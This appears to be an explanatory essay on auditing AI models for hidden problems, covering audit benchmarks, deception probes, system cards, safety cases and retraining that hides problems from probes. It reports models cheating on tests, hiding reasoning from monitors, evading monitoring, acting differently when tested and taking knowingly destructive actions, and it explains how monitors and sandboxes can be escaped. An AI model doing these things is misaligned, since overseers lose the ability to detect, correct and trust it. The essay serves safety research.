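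Sometimes a tool found the right clue but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to problems they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

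A more capable auditor would probably do better, and these results come from a single base model. But real problems may be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief training in one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, whereas a problem that develops over all of training may be more spread out. The benchmark also can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

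### What a clean audit is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much reassurance a clean audit should give:

P(problem | clean audit) = P(problem) × (1 − detection rate) / P(clean audit)

Suppose 10% of models like the one under test have a dangerous hidden problem. Suppose also that an audit detects 80% of these problems and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other models. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the problem, and 20 of those pass the audit. Of the 900 without it, 855 pass. So 20 of the 875 models that pass, or 2.3%, have the problem.

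Now suppose the 80% detection rate was measured on planted problems, and the audit detects only 30% of unfamiliar ones. If the real problem is unfamiliar, 70 of the 100 bad models pass, and a clean audit leaves a risk of 7.6%, only slightly better than the 10% we started with. Someone who thinks the problem is equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar should use a detection rate of 55%, which leaves a risk of 5%.

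The value of the audit therefore depends heavily on whether the planted cases resemble real ones. Developers have few models with confirmed, naturally occurring hidden problems to check this against. The best substitute is to plant problems in many different ways, including some that the audit's designers have never seen, and look at the worst results as well as the average. With the 22.2% success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, and the same assumed rate of false alarms, a clean audit would leave an 8.3% chance that the model has a hidden problem.

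An alarm is more informative than a clean result. If an audit detects 80% of problems, an alarm raises the probability of a problem from 10% to 64%. Even if it detects only 30%, an alarm raises the probability to 40%. This is a good reason to run audits even if they can't certify a model as safe.

### Deception probes

Much of the worry about hidden problems concerns models that deceive people, so a reliable lie detector would be very valuable. Researchers have tried to make one by training linear probes on a model's activations when it is honest and when it is deceptive. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports how well five such probes performed on new kinds of deception. Each probe's score was again the chance that it ranks a random positive example (here a deceptive one) above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

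*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes for deception. Three scored a perfect 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best score on two unfamiliar datasets combined was 0.722. In one of these datasets, as in the training data, the same answer could be honest or deceptive depending on the instructions, and the best probe scored 0.992. In the other, which used role-play, the deception was in the answer itself, and the best score was 0.706. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive more than deception itself.

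Suppose a probe's outputs for honest and deceptive answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and we set the threshold so that it flags 1% of honest answers. A probe that scores 0.992 would then catch about 86% of the deceptive answers, while one that scores 0.706 would catch about 6%.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained another probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. It did much better on the role-play data, scoring 0.964. The later paper suggests that model size may explain the difference, since earlier work found that larger models represent truth more linearly. If so, probes might improve as models grow. But one good result on role-play can't show how well a probe would work on a model that lies for reasons of its own.

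Tests on more kinds of lie are less encouraging. Kretschmar and colleagues built a benchmark called Liars' Bench to run such tests. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that the detectors they tested often failed to carry over from one kind of lie to another, particularly when nobody could spot the lie from the transcript alone, which is when people most need a probe.

However, a probe can be useful without being a general lie detector. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's activations at every token it produces. If a classifier raises a concern, automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and estimates that the whole system adds 20%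 to the computing cost of what it monitors. To be useful, the classifiers only have to catch some dangerous actions that would otherwise go unnoticed, without overwhelming the investigators with false alarms.

### Internal evidence in system cards

AI companies usually publish a system card with each model they release, describing its abilities and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's cards now include evidence from inside the model. *Section 4b*, a set of outside notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic identified sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception, and used them in an automated check of the model's training transcripts. In its card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at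 the time that these actions were transgressive.

This is a claim that something is present. It is useful because a model that knowingly breaks a rule needs a different remedy from one that misunderstands the rule. But it faces the usual difficulty of reverse inference. A feature that is active when a model breaks rules may represent the model's own judgement that the action is wrong, or only that the text is about a forbidden action.

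The most direct experiment tests whether models behave well because they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic found internal representations of being in a test in Claude Opus 4.6 and suppressed them. According to the result Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions and to help with misuse, while most other behaviour changed little. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or it may detect misuse partly by detecting signs of a test, in which case it would be just as likely to detect misuse by a real criminal.

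Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. Researchers could compare how active these representations are on harmful requests from real users and on similar requests in tests. If the representations are equally active on both, the second explanation becomes more likely. Researchers would also need to suppress other directions by the same amount, to check that the change didn't come from disturbing the model in general. The experiment may also have understated the effect, because the suppression reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested more than its unstated awareness.

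Test awareness weakens behavioural evidence in general, and OpenAI writes that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, achieved the best scores so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, which should make the tests more varied and perhaps harder to recognise as tests. The outside evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, examined whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

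Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company had rated this risk very low until shortly before. It announced the change in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explaining that incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A few real failures can reasonably outweigh many good test results, because they show that the tests missed something.

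OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to do so.

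Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour, misbehaviour that is harder to detect, or some of each. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 of them, while a newer model misbehaves 80 times and the monitor catches 40. The number of flags has halved, but misbehaviour has fallen by only a fifth. In other OpenAI tests, though, Astra respected security restrictions better than Sol, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that asked for evasion. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that test awareness limits what its alignment results show, and concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought. That need is probably the best practical argument for interpretability at the moment, because a model can leave a thought out of its written reasoning, but any computation it performs has to happen in its activations.

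### Safety cases

A developer has to combine all this evidence into a decision. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries do this by writing a safety case. In a post that sketches such cases for AI, Anthropic uses the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible, but that a good case would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

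Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use a similar definition but write "acceptably safe". Because the claim is limited to an acceptable risk in a particular setting, a developer can argue that the model probably has no dangerous tendency, that monitoring would probably catch it if it did, and that it couldn't do much damage in any event. The developer doesn't have to prove that the model contains no dangerous mechanism.

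Suppose there is a 7.6% chance that a model will attempt something dangerous, that monitoring misses 10% of attempts, and that the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the model runs) fails to contain 5%. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance of an attempt getting past both is

0.076 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00038

or about 0.04%. But a model that is clever enough to escape the monitor may also be good at escaping the sandbox. If the sandbox fails in half the cases that the monitor misses, the risk is ten times higher. A safety case therefore has to argue that the safeguards fail for different reasons, as well as that each one is good.

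OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to complete structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

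The technical requirements concern alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several. Developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and measure whether a model recognises tests, with limits beyond which work must stop. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

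According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese report on the guidelines, a member of another team must also look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, training pauses automatically. After a serious incident, researchers should find the cause with targeted ablation or resampling experiments. (Ablation here presumably means leaving out part of the training, not part of the network.) Such experiments would be stronger evidence than good test scores alone that a problem had been found and fixed.

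By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It also wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes a further OpenAI proposal that would require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability level. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

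Written safety arguments need scrutiny. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's public argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming (pursuing hidden aims while pretending to cooperate). They found new problems that materially affected the argument's scope. They also point out that developers who write their own safety cases are open to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives, which the internal dissent in OpenAI's guidelines can only partly correct.

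### How much to expect of interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for optimism in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes researchers will eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

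In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda argued that interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer of defence among several, but that neither it nor behavioural testing is on course to provide highly reliable safeguards against deception by very advanced systems. Interpretability tools make errors that are hard to measure, and failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none.

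The two positions are closer than they sound. An audit that detected 80% of problems would meet a goal of finding most of them, but it would still leave a 2.3% risk in the example above. It would greatly help someone choose which model to release, but would fall far short of a guarantee. The positions differ mainly on how fast detection will improve and whether it will improve for unfamiliar problems too.

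In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind accordingly announced a turn from trying to fully reverse engineer networks to "pragmatic" interpretability. The team now prefers to start with a practical safety problem, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks whose results people can check. AuditBench supports this approach, since tools that produced interesting features often didn't help the auditor.

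Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, and may have no mechanistic explanation short enough for people to understand. They would rather start with high-level patterns in a network's activity and work down. Their argument is a good objection to making safety depend on a complete explanation, but a much weaker objection to narrower uses of interpretability, because a probe can catch some dangerous actions even if nobody can explain the rest of the network.

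Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main meaning has revived some of the earlier optimism. The Hindustan Times says it is too early to tell whether his approach will scale to the millions of neurons in frontier models.

### When training responds to the measurement

A developer who finds a problem in a model will usually retrain it, and retraining can change what an interpretability tool measures without removing the problem. Neuroscientists seldom have to consider this difficulty. An electrode may damage tissue or pick up the wrong cells, but evolution didn't shape the brain to produce misleading recordings.

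Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. The penalty falls if the model becomes more honest, or if it represents deception in a way that the probe doesn't detect. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training may produce either, even if the model has no information about the probe.

In the earlier calculation, 125 of the 1,000 models raise an alarm, and 80 of those have a real problem. Suppose the developer retrains all 125 until they pass, and that this fixes the problem in 40 of the 80 but only hides it in the other 40. Every model now has a clean audit, but 60 are dangerous: the 40 with hidden problems and the 20 whose problems the audit missed the first time. A model with a clean audit now has a 6% chance of being dangerous, up from 2.3% before the retraining, although the audit itself hasn't changed.

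Under its guidelines, OpenAI tries to prevent this for written reasoning by hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model during training. Developers can protect a probe similarly by using it only to audit models, never to train them. This reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. If a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the probe, it is still selecting for whatever the probe fails to detect.

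The closest parallel in neuroscience is the cursor experiment, in which monkeys were rewarded according to the measurement but struggled to produce unfamiliar patterns of activity. Training changes a model's weights directly, so there is less reason to expect its old patterns of activity to limit the new ones it can produce.
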